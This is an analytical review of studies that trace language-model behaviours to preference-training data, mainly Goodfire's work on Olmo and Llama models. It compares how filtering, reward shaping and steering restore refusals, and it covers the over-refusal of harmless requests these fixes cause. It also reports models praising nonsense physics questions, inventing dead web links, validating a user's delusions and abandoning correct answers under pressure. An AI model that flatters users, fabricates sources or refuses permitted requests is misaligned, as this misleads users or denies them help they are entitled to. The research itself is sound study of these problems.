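According to the chart's caption, the overall ranking averages the recovery of the habits that a method was not targeting. A method that removed bold text and left everything else alone would therefore score close to zero, even though it did what the developer wanted. The ranking shows which methods reduce formatting in general, which helps a developer who wants plainer responses but not one who wants fewer emoji and just as many tables.

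A second chart shows that suppressing one habit usually suppressed the others too, especially with linear probes. A linear probe trained to recognize bold text seemed to respond to any kind of formatting, even though its training included examples of another style that it was supposed to ignore. It also detected bold text poorly, with an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the attention probe. Another linear probe, trained on labels for each token, scored 0.85, but the researchers didn't use it in these runs. A better choice of probe might have reduced the effect on other habits.

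Imprecise tools probably don't fully explain the spillover. A text search for bold can't mistake a table for bold text, yet Bhalla and colleagues report strong spillover across the methods generally. Chosen responses with bold headings often have tables and horizontal lines too, so a method that discounts one also discounts the others. The model may also have learned a general preference for heavily formatted answers, which any of the five habits can strengthen or weaken, as in the linked case from the flattery example.

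Features from a sparse autoencoder caused less spillover, but they also reduced the targeted formatting less. The researchers suggest that both results occurred because an autoencoder splits a concept such as bold text into several narrow features. The experiment used only one feature for each formatting habit, and that feature may have covered only part of the habit and affected related behaviors less. Using several features for each habit could reduce it further, but the researchers didn't test this.

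Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods need to represent how concepts relate to each other. For example, bold text and tables are both kinds of Markdown formatting, which is part of a chatbot's typical style. One approach they suggest, but leave to future work, is to subtract from the score for bold text the value predicted by a general style score. If a response scored 5 for bold text and its style score predicted 4, the training would act only on the remaining 1.

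## Did the fixes restore refusals and keep the capability gains?

In all four models, filtering and reward shaping reduced harmful responses to or below their level before preference training. Compared with ordinary preference training, the fixes changed accuracy by no more than about a point, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

The table shows the best setting that Bhalla and colleagues report for each method. All figures are percentages.

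| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| | Benign compliance | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| | Accuracy | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| | Benign compliance | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 | 91.6 |
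| | Accuracy | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| | Benign compliance | 90.0 | 100 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| | Accuracy | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tulu 3) | Harmful responses | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| | Benign compliance | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 | 98.8 |
| | Accuracy | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 62.4 |

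### The trade in Olmo 3 7B

Preference training raised Olmo 3 7B's accuracy from 54.1% to 62.9%, and neither filtering nor reward shaping reduced this gain. The two methods affected refusals differently.

Filtering out the 5% of pairs with the largest refusal gaps cut harmful responses to less than half the rate of the SFT model, the model before preference training. Benign compliance fell from 98.0% to 93.2%, which is better than the SFT model's 89.6%. Reward shaping cut harmful responses further, to 1.4%, but benign compliance fell to 80.4%, well below the SFT model's rate. There were probably 250 harmless prompts, in which case the filtered model refused 17, the reward-shaped model 49, and the SFT model 26.

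Filtering therefore reduced harmful responses by about 1.5 points for every point of benign compliance lost. Compared with filtering, reward shaping reduced harmful responses by another 4.4 points but lowered benign compliance by another 12.8 points. That additional step reduced harmful responses by only a third of a point for every point of benign compliance lost.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for. The harmless prompts in this test resemble jailbreaks, so the reward-shaped model would refuse fewer than a fifth of ordinary requests. But it would probably frustrate novelists and others whose harmless requests look suspicious. A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon might accept these refusals, while the developer of a writing assistant probably wouldn't.

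The other models show the same tradeoff to different degrees. Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses in all four models, but it lowered benign compliance below the SFT level in all except the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. With 250 prompts, chance could explain the shortfalls of 4.4 and 2.8 points in the two Llama models, but the 9.2-point shortfall in Olmo 3 7B is nearly three standard errors. Filtering kept benign compliance above the SFT level in every model.

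Bhalla and colleagues say only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. But by their own figures for compliance with harmless requests, that description fits filtering better. Filtering did less for Llama 3.1 8B, where it only brought harmful responses back to their level after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How the weight moves a model along the trade-off

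The researchers tried reward-shaping weights (λ) of −0.5, −1, −2 and −5 on the two small models and found that stronger weights moved them further toward refusing.

The loss formula suggests why strong weights also affect harmless requests. The table below shows a pair's pull at the start of training, which is 0.5 for an ordinary pair. Each column is for a different value of the chosen response's refusal score minus the rejected response's, in standard deviations of that score.

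| Weight λ | Refuses much less (−2) | Refuses slightly less (−0.5) | Refuses slightly more (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −5 | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

At a weight of −2, the pairs that clearly reward compliance have already lost almost all their influence. Changing the weight to −5 mostly affects pairs whose responses differ only a little, perhaps because one response contains a warning or an apology. Many of these pairs probably concern harmless requests, so the model learns to be more cautious there too. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could by applying the weight only to pairs with large differences.

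The right weight may differ between models. A weight of −2 left compliance with benign requests at 96.4% in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo but lowered it to 85.6% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also trained on different preference data. A developer would have to train several versions with different weights and compare them.

Filtering has a similar control, the share of pairs to drop. The researchers tried dropping 1%, 3% and 5% on the small models, and 5% worked best. Dropping 10% might have reduced both harmful responses and benign compliance further. The best weight for the small models was −5, the strongest they tried, and a weaker one might have given results closer to filtering's. Part of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from how strongly the researchers applied each one.

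### Steering and inoculation prompting

Steering worked less reliably. In the first version, the researchers pushed the model's activations away from refusal while it processed the chosen responses in selected pairs, so that it would have to learn refusal more strongly. This reduced harmful responses to 5.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, but also produced the lowest benign compliance of any method on that model. In the two large models, harmful responses fell only slightly, from 14.3% to 11.6% in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo and from 19.7% to 17.9% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

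The researchers then tried steering toward refusal on the rejected responses instead. Many of these responses are refusals, so the steering accounts for them and training does less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this second version, which is the one in the results table above, cut harmful responses to 8.8%. Compliance with benign requests and accuracy were both slightly higher than in the DPO model.

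No other fix reduced harmful responses this much without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The paper gives exact figures for this version in only one model, so the test would be worth repeating on the others. Anyone repeating it would need to check the steering direction, because the text describes it as positive but the results list a strength of −10.

Inoculation prompting is missing from the comparison because it brought no consistent benefit.

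### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Ai2 writes that Goodfire tested changes designed to reduce the safety regression "without sacrificing the model's broader capability gains". On the study's accuracy measure, the changes mostly preserved those gains. In Olmo 3 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, filtering and reward shaping each kept at least 99% of the gain from preference training. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, they kept a little over 90%. In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 83% and 70% respectively, but the total gain was only 3 points.

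"Broader" is harder to support because the 17 tasks don't directly test programming, factual knowledge, instruction following, tool use or conversation. A model can improve in one area and get worse in another. When Ettinger and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model preference training, its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

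The most important missing result is how well the repaired models converse. Preference training roughly doubled Olmo 3 7B's score on AlpacaEval, a much larger improvement than on the 17 tasks, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report whether the repaired models kept it. A model that refuses more, or that learned from fewer examples of good conversation, could lose some of this gain without any change in accuracy.

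The repaired model may also write worse stories, because many of the pairs that reward harmful compliance present the request as a story. The filter removes about 13,000 pairs, and Dolci has only about 6,400 pairs of creative writing, so the filter could remove a large share of them. None of the 17 tasks would reveal worse stories, but a creative-writing benchmark would, and the researchers already used one to test the poetic style.

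Even within the 17 tasks, the average can hide a large loss on one task. Each task counts for about 6% of the total, so a model could lose 17 points on logic puzzles while the average fell by only one point. The paper's results table gives only the average for the refusal experiments. The concern is realistic because the playfulness experiment, which has separate scores, showed losses concentrated in mathematics and logic.

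### How the researchers chose the settings

For each of the two small models, Bhalla and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of steering strength and share of pairs, three filtering shares, and four reward-shaping weights. They report the best result from each method. They don't describe separate tests for choosing the settings, so they appear to have used the same tests to choose the settings and to measure the results.

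Choosing the best of several settings makes the results look better than they would on new tests, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. The researchers tried the most settings for steering, so it benefited most. They also don't state how they weighed harmful responses against compliance with harmless requests when choosing a setting. With the chosen steering setting, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18% of the harmless requests, so they evidently gave safety more weight.

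On the two large models, filtering cut harmful responses by 64% and 75% from the DPO level, and reward shaping cut them by 76% and 98%. The researchers tried only one filtering share and one reward-shaping weight on each of these models, so picking the best of several settings can't explain the main result.

The study gives one figure for each model and setting, without repeated training runs or margins of error, whereas Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs for each score of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The large drops in harmful responses are unlikely to be noise, especially since they recur across models, but a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be noise. For instance, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy was 1.1 points higher with reward shaping than with ordinary preference training, but this doesn't show that reward shaping made the model more capable.

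### Whether the repair would survive reinforcement learning

Ai2's chat models go through reinforcement learning after preference training, but the repaired models did not. Goodfire says it wants to extend its method to reinforcement learning and other stages.

A later study gives some idea of what happens without a repair. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Ai2's released Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on two other collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. They sampled one response to each request and had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, judge whether it was unsafe. After supervised fine-tuning, the chat model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of SORRY-Bench requests and 4.8% of AILuminate requests, and DPO then increased the rate of unsafe answers.

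Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, but only to 3.9%. On AILuminate, the finished model gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of requests, twice the rate after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning did not fully undo the loss of safety, so developers have a reason to repair the earlier stage.

Ai2's own safety tests gave different results. In the scores it published for the same chat model, the safety average rose from 89.2 to 90.2 with DPO, then fell to 87.3 with reinforcement learning. For the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues report that the average rose at both stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 and then to 70.7, while Latif and colleagues found that DPO made this version less safe too. The tests use different requests and score answers differently, so whether a model seems to become safer or less safe can depend on which tests a developer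 uses. If a repair seems to work on Goodfire's tests, developers should therefore check it on others too.

The effect of reinforcement learning on a repaired model probably depends on what it rewards. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Training on instruction following lowered this to 10.3%, while training on general prompts raised it to 55.7%. These models never learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, so the changes may be larger than in a repaired chat model. Someone could check by running Ai2's reinforcement learning recipe on the filtered checkpoint and repeating the safety tests.

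### Is it a "Pareto improvement"?

Goodfire writes that preference training on Dolci or Tulu 3 forces a developer to trade safety for performance, and that data debugging "turns this tradeoff into a Pareto improvement", meaning a gain in at least one respect and a loss in none. Goodfire says training on the repaired dataset improves both safety and performance.

Goodfire is writing about what a developer gains or loses by doing preference training at all, so the natural comparison is with the SFT model. The table below shows this comparison for harmful responses, the overall safety score, benign compliance and accuracy.

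| Model | Filtering compared with SFT | Reward shaping compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety score falls from 84.9 to 83.5 | Benign compliance falls by 4.4 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | Better on all four measures | Benign compliance falls by 9.2 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Better on all four measures | Better on all four measures |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tulu 3) | Better on all four measures | Benign compliance falls by 2.8 points |

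Goodfire's claim holds for filtering in three of the four models and nearly holds in the fourth. Filtering also fits Goodfire's wording best, because it is the only one of the three methods that produces a repaired dataset. Judged on safety and accuracy alone, the claim holds for reward shaping in all four models, since it improves both. It holds in only one model if refusals of harmless requests also count against reward shaping.

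A developer who already uses the DPO model would compare the fixes with that model instead. Relative to the DPO model, filtering and reward shaping both reduce benign compliance in all four models, by 2.4 to 17.6 points, so neither is a Pareto improvement in any of them. Only steering in the 70-billion-parameter Llama is a Pareto improvement, and only the second version of steering makes much difference to harmful responses.

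The filter also removes pairs about harmless requests, so some of the lost compliance with those requests may be avoidable. A developer could use a classifier to identify harmful requests and remove only the pairs that contain them. Bhalla and colleagues don't report trying this, but their ranking and Ai2's published pairs would make it easy to test.

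## Why did the narrower behaviors persist after the fixes?

The fixes that restored refusals did much less to reduce four narrower behaviors, which Bhalla and colleagues had found by searching the preference pairs one kind of prompt at a time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with and without each fix and tested every model on 100 prompts per behavior, with lower scores being better.

| Behavior | Measure | SFT | DPO | Best fix | Share of increase removed |
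|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing web links on sensitive topics | Dead links in 100 responses | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praising users for nonsense physics questions | Rating from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Naming the benchmark that a description comes from | Share of prompts | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 12% |
| Writing fan fiction about gas that kills fish in a pond | Rating from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

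According to the researchers, only the reduction in links was statistically significant. For benchmark names, the best fix changed 2 responses out of 100. Preference training itself had clearer effects. For example, it raised the number of correct benchmark names from 8 to 25, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The search therefore identified behaviors that training strengthened, but the fixes mostly failed to prevent this.

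### Invented links

In the preference pairs that led the model to invent links, a user asks for resources on a sensitive subject, such as the stigma of unemployment. The chosen response lists reports and articles with web addresses, while the rejected one names organizations without linking to them. Goodfire concludes that the model learned "the appearance of helpfulness".

To measure this, Bhalla and colleagues extracted every web address from the responses and checked whether it led to a page. The test is rough because a link to a real but irrelevant page passes, and a working site that blocks automated requests may fail. The score is also a total, so a model that writes more links can score worse even if the same share of them work.

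The best fix was to delete the 9,732 pairs (3.75% of Dolci) whose chosen response matched a text search for web addresses. The model retrained without them still produced 354 dead links, almost ten times as many as the SFT model. If the search caught nearly every address, the model learned to produce dead links from data whose chosen responses contained almost no links.

The remaining pairs must have encouraged links indirectly. Perhaps they rewarded long, detailed lists of resources, and the model had already learned during supervised fine-tuning to attach links to such lists. Someone could test this by counting how many links each model adds per resource it recommends.

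Reward shaping was less effective. There were 429 dead links at the lowest weight, slightly more than with no fix, and 399 at the highest.

### Praise and benchmark names

In one of the physics pairs, a user is confused about the double-slit experiment. The chosen response includes "Great questions!" and treats the confusion as a sign of deep thinking. The rejected response calls the subject fascinating and starts on the analysis. For the test, the researchers added fake notation and meaningless equations to physics prompts and had GPT-5.5 rate how much each response praised the user's question.

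The average after preference training, 2.18, is still near the bottom of the scale. Most responses may have become slightly warmer, or a few may have become effusive. The rating measures only praise, not how often the model accepted the false physics.

Reward shaping lowered the average to 2.17 at a weight of 0.5, 2.09 at weights of 1 and 2, and 1.80 at a weight of 4. The largest improvement came at the highest weight the researchers tried, so a higher one might have removed more of the praise. It might also have lowered accuracy, which they don't report for these runs.

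In the benchmark pairs, a user describes a research idea and asks which of several datasets would suit it. In the published examples, both responses pick the same dataset. The rejected response gives only the dataset's name, such as "coco", while the chosen response also justifies the choice with details about the dataset's size and contents. The test gave the model a description of a benchmark with the name removed and used a text search to check whether the model's response contained the right name.

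Bhalla and colleagues worry that a model that has learned the details of a benchmark can't be tested reliably on it. But the score could also rise without any new knowledge, because these pairs reward longer answers, and a model that mentions several benchmarks is more likely to include the right one. Allowing only one guess per prompt would rule this out.

Deleting this group of pairs gave a score of 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 for ordinary preference training. The researchers also tried adding a fixed amount to the DPO margin of these pairs. Adding 5 cuts a pair's initial weight in the training update from 0.5 to less than 0.01, which is close to deleting it. Adding 2 or 5 gave a score of 0.23. With 100 prompts, chance could easily explain the differences between these scores, so there is no good evidence that either method had an effect.

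### The fan fiction

Ai2 and Goodfire both highlight the pond fan fiction example, in which the chosen response tells the story and the rejected one refuses. GPT-5.5 measured the behavior by rating responses on seven typical elements of these stories, including sound effects and a closing toast to friendship.

Bhalla and colleagues tried two ways of removing the pairs, and neither made a real difference to the score, which was 3.87 with all the pairs left in. Deleting the whole cluster, about 780 pairs or 0.3% of Dolci, gave a score of 3.91. Deleting only the roughly 260 pairs whose prompts contained words for passing gas gave 3.83.

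Goodfire acknowledges in its post that its fixes only partly reduced the invented links and the physics praise, but it doesn't mention the failure with the fan fiction. It says that its method identifies "the specific clusters of examples responsible" for a behavior, and Lubana made a similar statement to Ai2 about tracing regressions to individual examples. The retraining doesn't support either statement in the case of the fan fiction.

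The pairs do reward these stories, and the researchers correctly predicted that the model would write more of them. But only retraining can show whether the pairs were the cause, and in this case it produced no evidence that they were.

The researchers looked for another source by adapting their search to the SFT data, which has single responses instead of pairs. They found a much larger cluster of the same kind of fan fiction there. This fits the SFT model's score of 3.26, which suggests the model was already writing many of these stories. The researchers propose that other preference pairs, such as ones that reward fan fiction in general, then strengthened this existing behavior. They don't report testing this by training a model without the SFT cluster.

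The general decline in refusals could also explain the increase. Suppose a refusal scores 1 and a typical pond story scores 4.2 (both scores are invented). If the model went from writing the story for 71% of the prompts to writing it for 90%, its average would rise from about 3.3 to about 3.9, even if the stories themselves did not change. Thousands of other pairs in Dolci favor complying over refusing, so deleting a few hundred would hardly matter. Researchers could check this by counting refusals separately and by giving the same prompts to the Llama model trained without the 5% of pairs that most discouraged refusing.

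The fan-fiction pairs could still be a cause in a weaker sense. If they and some other group of pairs were each enough to produce the increase, deleting either group alone would change little, and only deleting both would show their effect. But a developer who had found the fan-fiction cluster and deleted it before training would have ended up with the same behavior, and could not have predicted that from the pairs themselves.

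### Too little data or tangled concepts?

Bhalla and colleagues give two related reasons why these behaviors persisted. The behaviors combine several concepts, such as physics and praise, and it is hard to target the combination separately from physics answers or praise in general. The researchers found the same problem with formatting, where suppressing one habit suppressed others. The clusters are also small, so the data may not contain enough examples for a fix to work.

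The second reason leaves open how the data could contain enough examples to teach the behavior but too few for a fix to remove it. The results for links and fan fiction suggest that much of the learning came from pairs outside the group that the researchers targeted. If so, a fix aimed at that group would fail however well it worked on the pairs in it.

The researchers say reward shaping can work when the data suit it, and they point to the models they had made more playful in general or more poetic in creative writing.

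The researchers built a direction for each trait from the SFT model's own responses. A Claude model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions, one to show the trait and the other to do the opposite. The SFT model answered 240 questions under each instruction, producing 2,400 responses. Another model removed responses that didn't follow their instructions. The researchers then took the difference in average activations between the two sets, as they had for refusal.

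Claude Opus 4.7 then compared the playful model's responses with those of an unmodified model and rated the difference on a scale of 0 to 4. Both the rating and the loss of accuracy rose steadily with the reward-shaping weight. The researchers warn that the rating measures signs of playfulness, so even a model whose writing is becoming incoherent can score high. They therefore had Claude rate coherence separately.

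For the poetic trait, a Qwen model picked out the creative-writing pairs, and the researchers dropped a miscellaneous category with many mistakes. The poetic model used more imagery and metaphor in creative writing but answered other prompts almost exactly as before. This is good evidence that training can change a behavior for one kind of prompt without changing it for all prompts.

Bhalla and colleagues take these results as evidence that sparse data, not a basic weakness of reward shaping, caused the earlier failures. But the successful experiments also used much larger weights, up to 32 and 64, compared with at most 5 for the narrow behaviors. They also strengthened a trait instead of suppressing one, which is probably easier. To strengthen a trait, the added term only has to push the model in the right direction, but to suppress one, it has to counteract everything in the data that encourages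 the trait, including pairs nobody has found.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either. The link filter removed more pairs than the poetic experiment targeted, but most of the invented links remained.

Researchers could run a better test by planting a habit tied to one kind of prompt, such as mentioning goblins only in recipes. They could plant it in 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% of the pairs and see at which percentages the fixes stopped working. Since they would know where every planted example was, they could tell whether the fixes failed because there were few examples or because other data encouraged the same habit.

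### Did preference training make models more sycophantic in general?

Goodfire found almost no overall change in sycophancy when it tested Llama 3.1 8B on 15 tasks from three public collections. Some tasks test whether a model adopts the user's political or philosophical views, and others test whether it flatters the user's work or takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Bhalla and colleagues found that the SFT model was already highly sycophantic on average.

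Reward shaping brought the average back to roughly the SFT level. A higher weight reduced accuracy without making the model less sycophantic. The researchers also searched Dolci for sycophantic responses, using a probe based on Goodfire's earlier work on OLMo 2, and found few clear examples outside the physics cluster. These results are hard to reconcile with an appendix to the paper, which describes sycophancy as a trait that "naturally emerges" with ordinary DPO training.

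*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) reached a different conclusion about Olmo 3 7B. It tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, the user objects, and the model answers again. The test used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake.

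The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. After preference training the rate was 31.6%, and reinforcement learning left it about the same, at 33.0%. The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint on parts of Dolci:

| Preference data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| All of Dolci | 31.6% |
| Only pairs judged by GPT | 21.1% |
| Only delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
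| Delta-learning pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Most of the increase therefore came from the delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Swapping the labels nearly eliminated the behavior, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer.

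### How neutral pairs can teach a model to give in

The pairs contain almost no examples of a model giving in. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of Dolci is multi-turn conversations, and that the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses make the correction and the chosen one is better written. A Claude model also checked every pair and found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Someone who read the pairs would expect training on them to make a model slightly less sycophantic.

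The researchers' explanation starts from the reward that DPO implies. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log [p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y)]

where the two probabilities are those that the two teacher models assign to response y. This reward depends on the ratio between the teachers, so it can strongly favor something that even the chosen teacher seldom does. In the test, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20.

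If Olmo's training had applied the whole ratio, with β equal to 1, the rate at which Olmo abandons an answer would have risen from 12.5% to 79%. The starting odds are 0.125/0.875, or 0.14, and the reward would multiply them by (0.136/0.006) / (0.864/0.994), or about 26, to give odds of 3.7. The actual rate was 38.1%, which is much lower than 79% but still far above either teacher's rate.

The formula doesn't explain how pairs that never show the situation can pass on this preference. Presumably the model learns to resemble the larger Qwen model in many small ways and picks up a tendency to give in as a result. Blank and colleagues found evidence that the effect is spread over much of the data. Training on about 75,000 random delta-learning pairs was enough to match the full dataset, and using the same kind of probe as Goodfire to remove up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behavior.

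The contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters too. Training Olmo to imitate only the chosen responses raised the rate to 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both raised it to between 32% and 45%.

The researchers also trained Olmo on responses from 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in Olmo's rate. Larger models often give in more, so this could partly reflect a difference in ability. The two OLMo 2 teachers help separate the explanations because the smaller, weaker model gave in more often, 46.4% of the time compared with 27.1% for the larger one. Training Olmo to prefer the smaller model's responses raised its rate to 17.9%, while training it to prefer the larger model's left it at 11.9%, so Olmo still became more like the teacher that gave in more.

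Other pairs of teachers fit this pattern less well. Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet training Olmo to prefer Qwen3-14B's responses over Qwen3-4B's raised Olmo's rate to 24.5%. Some other difference between strong and weak teachers must also encourage the behavior.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The base model probably doesn't explain the different results. Blank and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on Dolci's preference pairs, starting from Ai2's Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, and its rate rose from 11.4% to 28.6%. Goodfire's Llama had different SFT data but the same base model and preference pairs.

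Blank and colleagues also tried a second set of objections, in which the user names a specific wrong answer. Olmo gave in to these 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterward, while the Llama model's rate fell from 71.4% to 60.8%. The Olmo result matches Goodfire's finding that sycophancy was already high before preference training and barely changed afterward. Comparing the same two checkpoints can therefore lead to either conclusion, depending on what the user says.

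Goodfire's average could also hide a large change on a single task. Only one of its 15 tasks, in which the user asks whether the model is sure, closely resembles the test in which Olmo's rate more than doubled. If the score on that task alone rose by 20 points, the average would rise by only 1.3. The paper gives no scores for individual tasks, but Goodfire could settle the question by running the other study's test on its own two Llama checkpoints.

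The studies disagree about what it means to find few sycophantic pairs. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the data contain too little signal for a fix to change the behavior much. Blank and colleagues show that one kind of sycophancy can more than double even when the data contain no clear examples of it. This is a serious problem for predicting behavior from differences between chosen and rejected responses, because the relevant difference may never appear in the text. Goodfire's researchers don't report what their method predicts for this behavior.

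Changing the teachers, the models that write the responses, may work better than removing pairs. The original preference data for Tulu 3 came from many models, with GPT as the judge, and training on it lowered the Llama model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but used the two Qwen models to write new responses, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. This requires measuring sycophancy in each teacher beforehand, and developers can only do that for behaviors someone has already thought to test.

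## How else can behavior be traced to training data, and what do those methods find?

Bhalla and colleagues use the differences between chosen and rejected responses to predict what a model will learn. Other researchers estimate how each training example would change the model's parameters, compare the model before and after training, or have a language model read the data. These methods can find some things that Goodfire's misses. All of them have trouble with traits that pass from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of them.

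### Estimating influence from gradients

The gradient of a model's loss on a document gives the direction in which training on that document moves the model's parameters. If g(d) is the gradient for document d and η is the size of the training step, the parameters θ change as follows:

θ → θ − η g(d)

To a first approximation, the loss on a test question q then changes by

−η g(q) · g(d)

A positive dot product means training on the document makes the model better at the question. If a model had two parameters and g(q) were (1, 2), a document with gradient (3, 1) would score 5 and one with gradient (−2, 0) would score −2, so the first would help and the second would hurt. A researcher can calculate this score for millions of documents without retraining the model. Real gradients have billions of numbers, so researchers first compress them into much shorter lists.

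The formula describes one small step from one checkpoint. In real training, a document's effect also depends on everything else the model learns, which is one reason scores for single documents are unreliable.

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues dealt with this by averaging. The team, based mainly at Georgia Tech, wanted to know which parts of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data support its ability to reason about people's feelings and intentions. They used classifiers to sort web pages and scanned documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forum pages about social life. They sampled about 10,000 documents per group, 5.68 million in all, and averaged their influence on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

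The SocialIQA benchmark tests social reasoning. The other three test scientific reasoning (ARC-Challenge), knowledge of the social sciences, and knowledge of science and engineering (the last two are parts of MMLU). SocialIQA depended on different data from the rest. Across the 576 groups, its scores correlated only weakly with those of the other benchmarks (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with each other (0.76 to 0.86). Writing about literature and social life helped with SocialIQA, while technical documentation helped most with the other three. Factual knowledge about society therefore seems to depend on much the same data as factual knowledge about science.

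The researchers checked these scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model to get worse at particular documents. In each topic, they made the model forget either the most influential documents or random ones. They did this three times for each of the 24 topics. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the project's page for the version accepted at a conference, gives the median difference in accuracy lost:

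| Benchmark | Extra loss from forgetting influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 0.20 points |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. This may be because the 576 groups leave out code, mathematics collections, scientific papers and Wikipedia, which may matter most for scientific questions.

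Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes this test but gives only the result for SocialIQA. It also presents the test as a way to find out what would happen if the researchers deleted the data. Unlearning doesn't quite answer that question, because a model that had never seen the documents might have learned the same things from other documents. Retraining would answer it, but repeating pretraining for each topic would be extremely expensive.

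The whole project used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or more than four years on a single GPU. Preference datasets are much smaller, so the same kind of analysis is practical for them, as Xiao and Aranguri's comparison of ranking methods on OLMo 2 showed.

### From ranking examples to predicting the outcome

While studying Olmo's values, Sun and colleagues noticed that after preference training, Olmo 3 7B would validate the delusions of a user who seemed psychotic. They ranked Dolci's preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method. The top pair rewarded complying with a request, and the bottom pair rewarded refusing one. That fits the change in behavior, but even an accurate ranking doesn't explain why pairs like the first had more effect than pairs like the last.

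They argue that predicting the change from the whole dataset is a better test of understanding, and they tried this for 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property. For each value, they built a direction from example responses that supported or opposed it. They then averaged the difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses across the dataset and measured how far this average pointed along each direction.

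The method predicts only how the changes in values rank against each other, not whether a particular value will rise or fall. The directions for different values share a large common component, so a dataset can point along a value's direction for reasons unrelated to that value. Comparing values with each other reduces this problem.

Sun and colleagues got similar predictions from just 1% of each dataset. For Dolci, that would be about 2,600 pairs, so looking for broad changes would take very little work. The method would work poorly for narrow changes, because a random 1% of Dolci would contain only about eight pairs from the pond fan-fiction cluster. The researchers also have to list the values in advance, whereas Goodfire's clusters can reveal a concept that nobody thought to list.

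In another experiment, Olmo became more cautious when trained on only the more cautious half of a set of chat conversations than when trained on the full set. This supports the idea that examples pushing behavior in opposite directions partly cancel out, and that their average matters more than any single example.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A developer can also look for changes in the model without examining the training data, but some new behaviors are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath, 2025) describes a method that makes such behaviors more common by exaggerating what training changed.

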